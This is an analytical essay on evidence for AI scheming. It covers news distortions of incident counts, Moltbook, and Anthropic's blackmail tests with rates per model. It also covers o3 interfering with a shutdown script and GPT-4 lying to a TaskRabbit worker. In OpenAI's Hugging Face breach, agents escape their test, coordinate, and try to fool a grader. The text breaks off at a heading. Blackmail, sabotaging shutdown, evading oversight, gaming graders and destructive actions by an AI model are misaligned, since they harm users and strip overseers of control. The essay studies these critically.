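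The examples suggest that the most harmful incidents were not the most deceptive. Claude Code destroyed a company's online infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a user's whole drive. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave a stranger tokens worth about $270,000. The researchers say poor understanding of instructions could explain these cases better than a hidden aim.

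The clearest deceptions did less damage. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then insisted that the user had sent the message. In another, Kimi, a Chinese model, was supposed to start a session with Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. The wiped drive and the forged approval were separate cases, so an advocate who describes them together gives the impression of a single agent that is both destructive and deceptive.

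News coverage soon stopped making this distinction. Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming" and gave the number of transcripts as 18,000, a tenth of the real figure. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) called the incidents cases of "AI misuse", which would put the blame on the users.

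Coverage also left out context. Common Dreams described Google's Gemini as manipulating a user "like a jealous partner" after the user showed it another AI's comments on some code. According to the paper, the user had apparently told Gemini to adopt a mocking tone. Common Dreams illustrated the story with a post from AISafetyMemes, an account devoted to warnings about AI. Advocates thus help spread the kind of posts used in the count, which they can then cite.

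The researchers are partly responsible for the confusion. Their title uses "scheming incidents", they sometimes drop "related" in the text, and one of their charts labels the same 698 events "misalignment incidents". The observatory now publishes counts under a third name, "loss-of-control incidents", which it defines as cases with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The name suggests something much worse than the definition does. Yue, for instance, regained control of her agent by shutting it down.

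### Is the word "scheming" fair?

Satyen Bordoloi, a journalist in Mumbai, objects that "scheming" implies a self with hidden wants, which language models lack. He thinks all 698 cases could come from failures of ability or badly set permissions, and compares the agents to a toaster that burns the bread. His point about connotations is fair, as the headlines show. But the paper's definition concerns what a system does and whether it hides it, neither of which requires consciousness. The toaster comparison also doesn't explain why an agent forged an approval, which needs explaining even if the reason turns out to be dull.

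The authors concede much of his case. They write that the line between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" is "inherently blurred", and that it is hard to establish scheming in any single incident. They also warn against relying on a model's written reasoning, because it may not reflect what drove the output. They reply that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation as models get better at following complicated instructions. Future researchers can check whether the same behaviour persists in agents that clearly understood what they were told, since simple incompetence wouldn't explain it there.

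Bordoloi also complains that nobody asks what role the human owner played in the attack on Shambaugh. The paper does address this. The owner later published the agent's instructions, which contained no explicit call for such an attack. That makes a direct order less likely, but the owner may have said other things to the agent. Instructions can also encourage aggression without an explicit order, as Grok's did in July 2025.

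### Is the rise real?

The increase from 65 to 319 is too large to be random variation. The researchers calculated p-values far below one in a billion, but these don't show what caused the increase. The possible causes they list are better models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report and changes in how models tend to behave. Only the last would mean that a typical agent had become less obedient.

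Suppose that agents behave exactly as well in the last month as in the first, and defy their users once in every 1,000 sessions. Twice as many people use them, though, and because such stories have become popular, users are twice as likely to post a screenshot when it happens. With invented numbers:

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Sessions in which the agent defies its user | 1,000 | 2,000 |
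| Share of these that users post on X | 2% | 4% |
| Convincing reports | 20 | 80 |
| All posts about AI misbehaving | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| Convincing reports as a share of all such posts | 0.2% | 0.47% |

The number of reports quadruples, while the rate of defiance stays at one in 1,000.

The last two rows bear on the paper's main defence, which is that incidents grew much faster than general talk about scheming, so the rise cannot simply reflect more talk. In the paper's data, credible incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of screened posts. The share also more than doubles in the invented example, because most of the talk concerns chatbots and grows slowly while the use of agents grows fast. Comparing incidents with other posts can correct for growing interest in the subject, but not for growing use of agents. That would require the number of agent sessions, which the researchers say they don't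 have.

Use of agents almost certainly did grow. OpenClaw, the free agent software involved in both Yue's case and Shambaugh's, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models for agents in February 2026. The increase in incidents also came late in the period. Subtracting the first and last months from the total leaves 314 incidents for the 88 days in between, or fewer than four a day, compared with ten a day in the last month. A jump at that point is consistent with either a surge of new users or new models that behave worse, and the paper's data cannot show which.

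Common Dreams' phrase "nearly five times as often" is therefore wrong, because it describes a rate and the paper measured only a count. Bordoloi makes the opposite mistake when he divides 698 by roughly 180,000, gets 0.39%, and concludes that AI shows no scheming the other 99.61% of the time. The 180,000 are posts that complain, joke or worry about AI, not a sample of ordinary sessions, so a post that doesn't prove misbehaviour doesn't show that an agent behaved well. His suggestion to sample ordinary conversations is sounder, although his proposed 100 users would be too few to measure something rare.

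### Fakes, duplicates and the model that keeps score

Anyone can fake a screenshot. The researchers note that nobody can doctor a shared chatbot link, but they had to accept screenshots too because links don't capture most agent sessions. Claude filtered out posts that looked like jokes or advertising, which helps catch careless fakes but not good ones. Fakes would produce a false trend only if their share of the total grew. That could happen when a certain kind of story suddenly attracts attention, but nobody has shown that it did.

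The researchers tested Claude's scoring on 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. This is a good result, but the researchers had chosen Claude from nine models because it did best on those same 52 posts.

A test this small can't reveal rare errors, which matter when a model reads 183,420 posts. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, about 183 of the 895 reports it accepted, or a fifth, would be false. Such errors cast more doubt on the total than on the trend, because they should grow roughly in line with the number of posts. That number rose 1.7-fold, so false reports alone could not produce a 4.9-fold rise.

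Duplicates also inflate the total. The software had grouped five posts about Replit deleting data, but the researchers split them into five incidents because they were spread over 93 days. According to the paper, one post reported the deletion of a database of more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, and another was "a later report of the production database deletion". Both appear to describe what happened to Lemkin in July 2025, three months before the study period began. Two more posts described Replit wiping a codebase during a test run and lying about it. The researchers treated that as a separate event, but some press reports had described Lemkin's case in nearly the same words. The fifth post was a round-up of destructive actions by several agents, including Replit's. All five may therefore go back to a single incident. A few extra cases among 698 hardly matter, but the researchers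 did not check groups of only two posts in the same way, and the software may have missed other retellings.

Another weakness of the scoring is that it combines the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour in one number, so a well-documented trivial incident and a poorly documented disaster can both get a 5. METR's catalogue of agent incidents avoids this by giving separate scores for how far an agent overstepped and how much it deceived.

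According to the paper, the count also misses many incidents. It covers only X, where programmers are overrepresented, and many companies would not let staff post about a failure. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698. The undercount doesn't make the trend reliable, because a count that is far too low can still grow faster than the actual number of incidents.

The study compares its method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is a good one because such reports can reveal a problem that nobody expected, but regulators need other data, such as the number of prescriptions, to work out how common it is. For revealing problems, the study's best evidence is what it calls "proofs of existence", which are plausible cases of agents getting around restrictions and lying about it during ordinary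 work. These cases should change the mind of anyone who believed that this happens only in laboratories, regardless of the trend in reported incidents.

### A record July

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported the figures the observatory released in late August 2026: over 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year. By comparison, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries of all kinds in three months. In one new case, an OpenClaw agent got its Australian user into a popular gym class by removing another member from the waiting list. Most incidents did little harm, but the observatory said a growing share showed more serious deception or misalignment.

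The original study had found 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12. If July's total was a little over 300, and that was "almost double" June's, then June's was a little over 150, so the count had fallen by about half since the winter and then recovered. July may still be the record for a calendar month. But unless the observatory changed its method in between, monthly reports were at about the same level as five months earlier, despite newer models and presumably more users. An advocate who quotes only June and July leaves out the earlier fall and gives the impression of a steep climb.

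Public attention may explain some of July's rise. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became news mid-month, and people who have just read about a disobedient agent are more likely to notice and post about their own. The observatory also found more serious cases, which is harder to explain this way, unless the news encouraged people to post the more dramatic ones.

The OECD's automated monitor then recorded the July count as an incident. Its entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), came from a news report about the observatory's figures. Anyone who adds the two sources together will count some events twice.

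### Getting better numbers

AI companies know how many sessions they run, a figure the observatory lacks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a monitoring system on tens of millions of its own staff's coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because employees were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions. If OpenAI published this rate for each new model, outsiders could see whether it was rising. They would still have to trust OpenAI's definition of what counts as severe and its monitor's ability to detect it.

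METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* examines fewer cases more closely. It lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every incident. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

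This list can't show a trend either, since METR picked the cases it found most interesting from its own tests and added any that companies had described in enough detail. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* presents the findings as misbehaviour "inside the companies that built them". That describes some of the cases, but 18 of the 44 came from METR's own evaluations.

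The observatory wants governments to make companies monitor and report serious incidents, and to have emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's RAISE Act, which requires such reports from companies that train the most expensive models. Matias and Zhang doubt that these reports would be enough. The developer of an open model cannot see what happens once other people run it, so they want the businesses that build and deploy agents to report too. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there is no common standard for what counts as an AI incident or how to investigate one. Without a standard, a company could report fewer incidents by narrowing its definition.

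Transluce, an American nonprofit, looks for incidents without waiting for a company or user to report them. It searches for traces that agents leave on the public internet, for instance in the records of urlquery, a website-scanning service. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a September 2026 report on agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In October, volunteers working with Transluce described agents that tried to get past the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and bot checks while taking a benchmark test. The volunteers could not establish that any attempt succeeded.

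This method avoids the problem of faked screenshots and catches agents whose users never noticed or complained. But traces on a website seldom reveal who sent the agent or what it was told to do, and several entries list the model and operator as unknown. Outsiders cannot tell in those cases whether the agent disobeyed its instructions or followed them, and the companies and operators who could settle the question have no general duty to answer.

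## Staged, elicited and misreported incidents

Reporters and researchers found out who had set up the events behind several of the most famous stories about dangerous AI, and how. People often dismiss such stories as "staged", but they use the word for three different things. A misreported incident did not happen as described. In a staged incident, people wrote or directed what the audience took for an AI system's own behaviour. Elicited behaviour is what a model really did in a scenario that researchers built to draw out that behaviour.

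Misreported, staged and elicited incidents each weaken a different part of the argument from incident to catastrophe. The argument assumes that the event happened and that the system's own behaviour explains it. A misreported event doesn't meet the first assumption, and a staged one doesn't meet the second. Elicited behaviour can meet both, so the dispute is then about whether the model would do the same thing in any other setting.

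### The Air Force drone

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. The society's report of the talk, which Willison (2023) excerpted on June 1, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. Its training had rewarded it for destroying sites, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and "attacked the operator in the simulation". When its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

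The story spread quickly. TWZ, a military news site, wrote that it sounded as if it came from the *Terminator* films. In a notice added on June 2, the society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such a simulation, PolitiFact reported. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", because the outcome was plausible.

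He may be right that the scenario is plausible, since systems that learn from rewards do find shortcuts their designers never wanted. The story explains that problem well. But the inventor of a thought experiment chooses its ending, so it isn't evidence of what a real drone would do. Anyone who became more worried because they believed a drone had actually done this should have dropped that added worry on June 2.

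Even if the simulation had been real, a programmer would have had to make the operator and the tower possible targets, and then neglect to penalise the drone for attacking them. The result would have shown that the drone exploited a badly written scoring rule, which is worth knowing but much less surprising than the story sounded.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw, the software behind Summer Yue's agent. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos about the end of humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. A *New York Post* headline read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall" (quoted in Reason, 2026).

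PauseAI's *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* told readers that if they ever needed "a warning of the potential risks of AI, this is it". The post listed popular Moltbook threads about breaking free of human control and said AI had written them. A few paragraphs later, it acknowledged that some posts were "not authentic" but said "the majority do seem to be".

PauseAI had little basis for that estimate. Wiz, a cloud security company, had found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. Wiz's researchers also edited a live post to confirm that they could.

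MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion about the posts that bots did write. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the magazine describing them as "more puppetry than autonomy", since people created the accounts and told the bots how to behave. One of the magazine's sources said that nothing on the site happened "without explicit human direction". That goes too far if it means that people dictated every post, because an owner who gives an agent a personality and leaves it running influences what it writes but doesn't choose each sentence.

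The most useful debunking came from Harlan Stewart, an AI risk advocate who works on communications at MIRI. He looked into the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac reported that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart told Fortune (2026) that the site was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between. He also maintained that AI scheming is a real problem, according to *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026). He had reasons for this view that did not depend on Moltbook.

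Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to measure how many accounts posted autonomously and how many were influenced by people. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

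The 15.3% figure is probably too low. An agent decides whether to post each time it wakes, and one that posts on a random half of those occasions would score about 0.7, in the ambiguous range, with no human involved. Li also expected promotional content and the characteristics of the owners' accounts to match the timing, and neither did. Li concludes that the three measures capture different kinds of human influence, but timing may be a weak measure. The finding about the viral posts is better supported because Stewart reached a similar result for three screenshots using a different method.

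A defender of PauseAI later commented under its post that nobody should think the group considered Moltbook very dangerous in itself, calling it "an illustrative example". This defence is inadequate because the post used Moltbook as more than an illustration. It called the site a milestone and "a step closer" to the apocalypse, and drew conclusions from it, including that AI's intentions do not always align with people's and that agents can organise themselves into a network. Those claims depend on agents having done the organising.

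The comment makes a better point when it describes trying to tell the agents from the jokers and cryptocurrency scammers as events unfolded: "It was too large, too fast." Confusion about what AI systems are doing would be a real problem in an emergency, and Moltbook is fair evidence of that regardless of who wrote the posts.

Critics can overreach too. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 wrote that "Everything about Moltbook is hype", but the security failure was real. The open database exposed the login keys of 1.5 million agents, and anyone could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read. PauseAI's list of popular threads included "Every Agent Here is Leaking Credentials", which was a more accurate warning than the call to break free from human control but had only 100 comments, compared with 3,676.

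Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests judging such material by its causes and effects outside the conversation, which doesn't require settling whether an AI means what it writes. For example, if an agent complains about the dull work its owner gives it, one can check whether the owner really gives it that work. By this standard, a manifesto with no outside effects is weak evidence of a plan, even if an agent wrote all of it unprompted.

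### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's blackmail tests produced real results in an invented scenario. The company first described the behaviour in May 2025, in the safety report for Claude Opus 4, and about a month later it published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic gave each model the role of "Alex", an agent that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. The emails show that an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair.

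In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, while the company was moving to a more global strategy. To close off the honest ways to resist, the researchers wrote emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. They asked each model to think through its next steps, and ran the scenario 100 times per model. In a second version, they removed the instruction about American interests and stated that the replacement model had the same goals.

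| Model | Blackmail with conflicting goals and replacement | Blackmail with replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
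| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

The models differ so much that "AI models blackmail people" is a poor summary. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when it had no conflicting goal, while Claude Opus 4's hardly changed. When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

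A separate scenario gave models the chance to leak military blueprints to a competitor. The researchers assured each model that it would not be replaced, yet every model still leaked the documents in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Self-preservation therefore cannot fully explain the harmful choices. When told directly not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

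Anthropic described the study's limits in detail. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and forced a choice between failure and harm that real work rarely presents. They also placed the important facts close together, so a model may have used the affair because it seemed to be there for a reason. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use and did not expect the scenarios to be common. The high percentages also come from 100 runs of one story, so they measure how reliably a model reacts to that story rather than how it behaves across different situations.

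It is unclear whether the models took the scenario to be real. In one variation, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. But the comparison relies on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic said it could not be sure of any conclusion drawn from it.

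### From a scenario to a headline

Some headlines reported the blackmail without the caveats. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, said at the top of the *Fortune* article that the test was fictional, but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought the engineer was real. Other headlines said that the model "will scheme" or had "resorted to blackmail", according to Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Goldman argued that companies should publish such results and that the public also needs the context to understand them.

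Some retellings changed the facts. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said on television that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", as Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports. In fact, the researchers had given the models access to the email, though not permission to misuse what they read there.

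Advocates have also omitted details when citing these tests. Yudkowsky and Soares list Claude Opus 4's blackmail as evidence of alien drives alongside cases in which chatbots affected real users, although no real person received a threat in the blackmail case. David Krueger's remark about models willing to kill to survive refers to a more extreme scenario, as does the word "murder" in the title of Drew Spartz's video. In that scenario, the executive is trapped in a dangerously hot server room with little oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Seven of the ten models in the final results cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs.

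Krueger's phrase accurately describes what the models chose but is too definite about why. The models in that test faced replacement and had also been instructed to serve American interests. GPT-4.5 mentioned both in its reasoning for cancelling the alert. Readers of the op-ed would need to know that Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived".

Anthropic wanted the results to be memorable. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The team wanted something "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment. That is a legitimate reason to choose a vivid example, and it doesn't make the results less accurate. But the people who designed the scenario wanted a dramatic outcome, so anyone who describes the results to a legislature should also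 explain the conditions that produced them.

### David Sacks's objections

About a year after the tests, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Fox Business that the study was "irresponsible". He said that the researchers had needed to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" and had left blackmail as the model's only logical response. He also said that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild". He has separately accused Anthropic of timing its warnings to its product releases.

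Anthropic concedes the first point in substance, though its write-up omits the number of revisions. If researchers keep changing a prompt until a model misbehaves, the result is weak evidence of how often it would misbehave otherwise. In likelihood-ratio terms, such a result was probable whether or not AI systems are dangerous. However, the researchers had tuned the prompts only on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed at similar rates without that tuning. Anthropic had not necessarily expected this result, which is the most informative in the study.

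Sacks is less convincing when he says that the AI "is not scheming" but following a form of instruction. The models were not instructed to blackmail anyone. GPT-4o faced the same supposedly inescapable choice and declined to blackmail in 85% of runs, so the scenario did not force models to blackmail. Following the stated goal too zealously explains GPT-4.1's behavior well, because it stopped blackmailing when the goal was removed. It cannot explain why Claude Opus 4 kept blackmailing without the goal, or why that model blackmailed in 37% of runs after being instructed not to.

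Whether Sacks's claim about cases outside experiments holds depends on how closely a real case must match. An agent's article attacking the engineer Scott Shambaugh comes fairly close. The agent responded to an obstacle by attacking his reputation, but there was no secret and no threat to reveal one. If the claim is that agents never harm outsiders while pursuing a task, the break-in at Hugging Face has since refuted it. Sacks can still fairly say that reports of AI blackmail outside experiments are far rarer than the percentages in the table might suggest.

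The charge about timing is hard to test, because developers normally publish a safety report when they release a model. Goldman notes that critics had complained when Google published a report weeks late and when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A company that waited until sales had settled down would be hiding the risks from its first customers. Gary Marcus, who shares few of Sacks's political aims, sees the same pattern. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he calls it "scare, hype, release" and traces it back to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019.

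The research would have been unusual advertising. Anthropic's newest model tied for the highest blackmail rate, and Goldman describes a backlash from people who said the safety report made them distrust the product. The larger study also came out when Anthropic had no new model to launch. Sacks has a stake in the argument too. Pietsch reported that in October 2025 he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. As with Anthropic's motives, his stake is a reason to check his claims but isn't enough to reject them.

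### What the chimpanzees have to do with it

A more careful critique came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. In his longest sequence, Nim used 16 signs to beg for an orange.

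Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research risks the same mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies models have beliefs and desires. They also note that most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who already expect superintelligence soon. They want better research because they take seriously the risk that AI might scheme or even threaten human existence.

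Critics argue that the blackmail scenario pushed the model so hard towards one answer that it reveals little about how the model would act in a less contrived situation. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence in real life. The comparison explains why a model might behave badly when a scenario calls for it. It is less reassuring when an agent has access to a real company's email, because a threat the agent sends while playing a role still reaches the victim.

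The complaint about missing controls applies better to other studies than to Anthropic's blackmail study. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, researchers told a model to give wrong answers and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Anthropic did run controls, which established that goal conflicts and threats caused the blackmail. However, the published rates include no comparison with a scenario in which the model could also protest honestly. Anthropic says models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, but the tables do not show how strong that preference was.

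### What a contrived test is good for

Defenders of such tests reply that the purpose is to find conditions under which a dangerous behaviour appears, so that developers can discover it before a customer does, and not to measure how often models blackmail people. Car makers run crash tests for a similar reason, and those tests are accepted even though drivers rarely aim at walls. But safety engineers can base crash tests on records of real accidents, and they do not report the tests as accidents. Researchers on AI blackmail have no comparable records, so they have to guess which scenarios resemble the future.

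One suggestion is to publish how much effort a test took. If a skilled person needs 200 attempts to make one model blackmail and 2,000 to make its successor do so, the successor is probably safer in this respect, though neither figure measures how likely blackmail is in ordinary work. On this view, Sacks's number would be a useful measurement as well as an accusation.

Developers can also use the tests to check whether training helps. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic's Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on that test but not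 in separate audits.

An advocate who cites the 96% in late 2026 should mention that it comes from a 2025 model and that Anthropic has since found ways to reduce such behaviour. It is too early to call the problem solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail story is also famous, and Anthropic published the code, so a newer model may recognise the scenario and behave better because of it.

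### Refusing to shut down

Another widely repeated result has a simpler explanation than the headlines suggested. In May 2025 Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had "sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to prevent itself from being turned off", despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade had given models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. By Palisade's count, o3 rewrote the shutdown script and continued with the problems in 7 of the 100 runs that explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

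The words "to prevent itself from being turned off" describe a motive as well as an action. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same setup. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. When they read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, they found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they clearly stated that complying with a shutdown took priority, even over unfinished work, Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model all stopped resisting.

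Summerfield and colleagues make the same point with an example about desserts. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would see this as a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its math problems and shutting down may also just be responding to conflicting prompts.

An off switch should work even when instructions are ambiguous, however, because people often write ambiguous instructions. An agent that resolves the ambiguity by disabling the switch is dangerous whether it values its own survival or is only trying to finish its task. Palisade later tightened its instructions too, and reported that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes interfered with shutdown. Ambiguity therefore may not explain every case, but Google DeepMind's result is a strong reason not to cite the original experiment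 as proof of a survival instinct.

### Three questions about a retelling

Readers who find one of these stories in an op-ed can learn a lot by asking who wrote the scenario, what the model had been told, and whether the op-ed's writer discloses this. An advocate can answer all three questions in one sentence, for example: "In a fictional scenario that Anthropic's researchers wrote to leave no honest way out, Claude Opus 4, instructed to serve American interests, tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs." This account is still alarming, and nobody can later discredit it by revealing that the scenario was staged.

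OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model pretended to be blind. The *New York Times* included the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity.

Researchers set up the exercise in which GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker, and one of them suggested using TaskRabbit, according to Summerfield and colleagues. The researcher also browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. Retellings often leave these details out. The prompts and transcript are not public, so it is unclear whether the researcher hinted that the model should lie. Without those records, the story is decent evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly, but not that it would have thought of the plan by itself.

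## Three readings of the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face is far better documented than GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI let outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts showing what its agents did and how they reasoned. But most commentators had already chosen an interpretation in July, when the public had seen little more than two company announcements. Some called the breach a warning shot, some blamed careless engineers, and some called it advertising. The later findings count most against the claim that it was advertising.

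### What the investigators found

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was a separate copy of a model with its own puzzle, and OpenAI meant it to work alone and offline. Many agents escaped the test environment, began to communicate and eventually broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

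| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| July 8 | With hacking tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
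| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and says so publicly the next day |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their findings |

OpenAI therefore took about eight days to notice that its agents were attacking another company.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, showed that the event was much larger than outsiders had thought. About 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

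METR also corrected the motive given in OpenAI's first announcement, that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer to any puzzle, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the method in their instructions. They spent days looking for a way to fool the grader, and many hoped that Hugging Face's servers held clues about how it worked. METR used software to sort 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack by motive. The software found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work, though METR had no time to check this sorting carefully.

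OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents anticipated, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. David Spies's explanation was that stealing the answer key was the only reliable way to get a high score, but this described the test its designers had published, not the version OpenAI was running.

METR's investigation was brief for an event of this size. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and AI agents did much of the reading because most transcripts were very long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about how the agents in the breach behaved,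 but little about how careful OpenAI was.

### The breach as a warning shot

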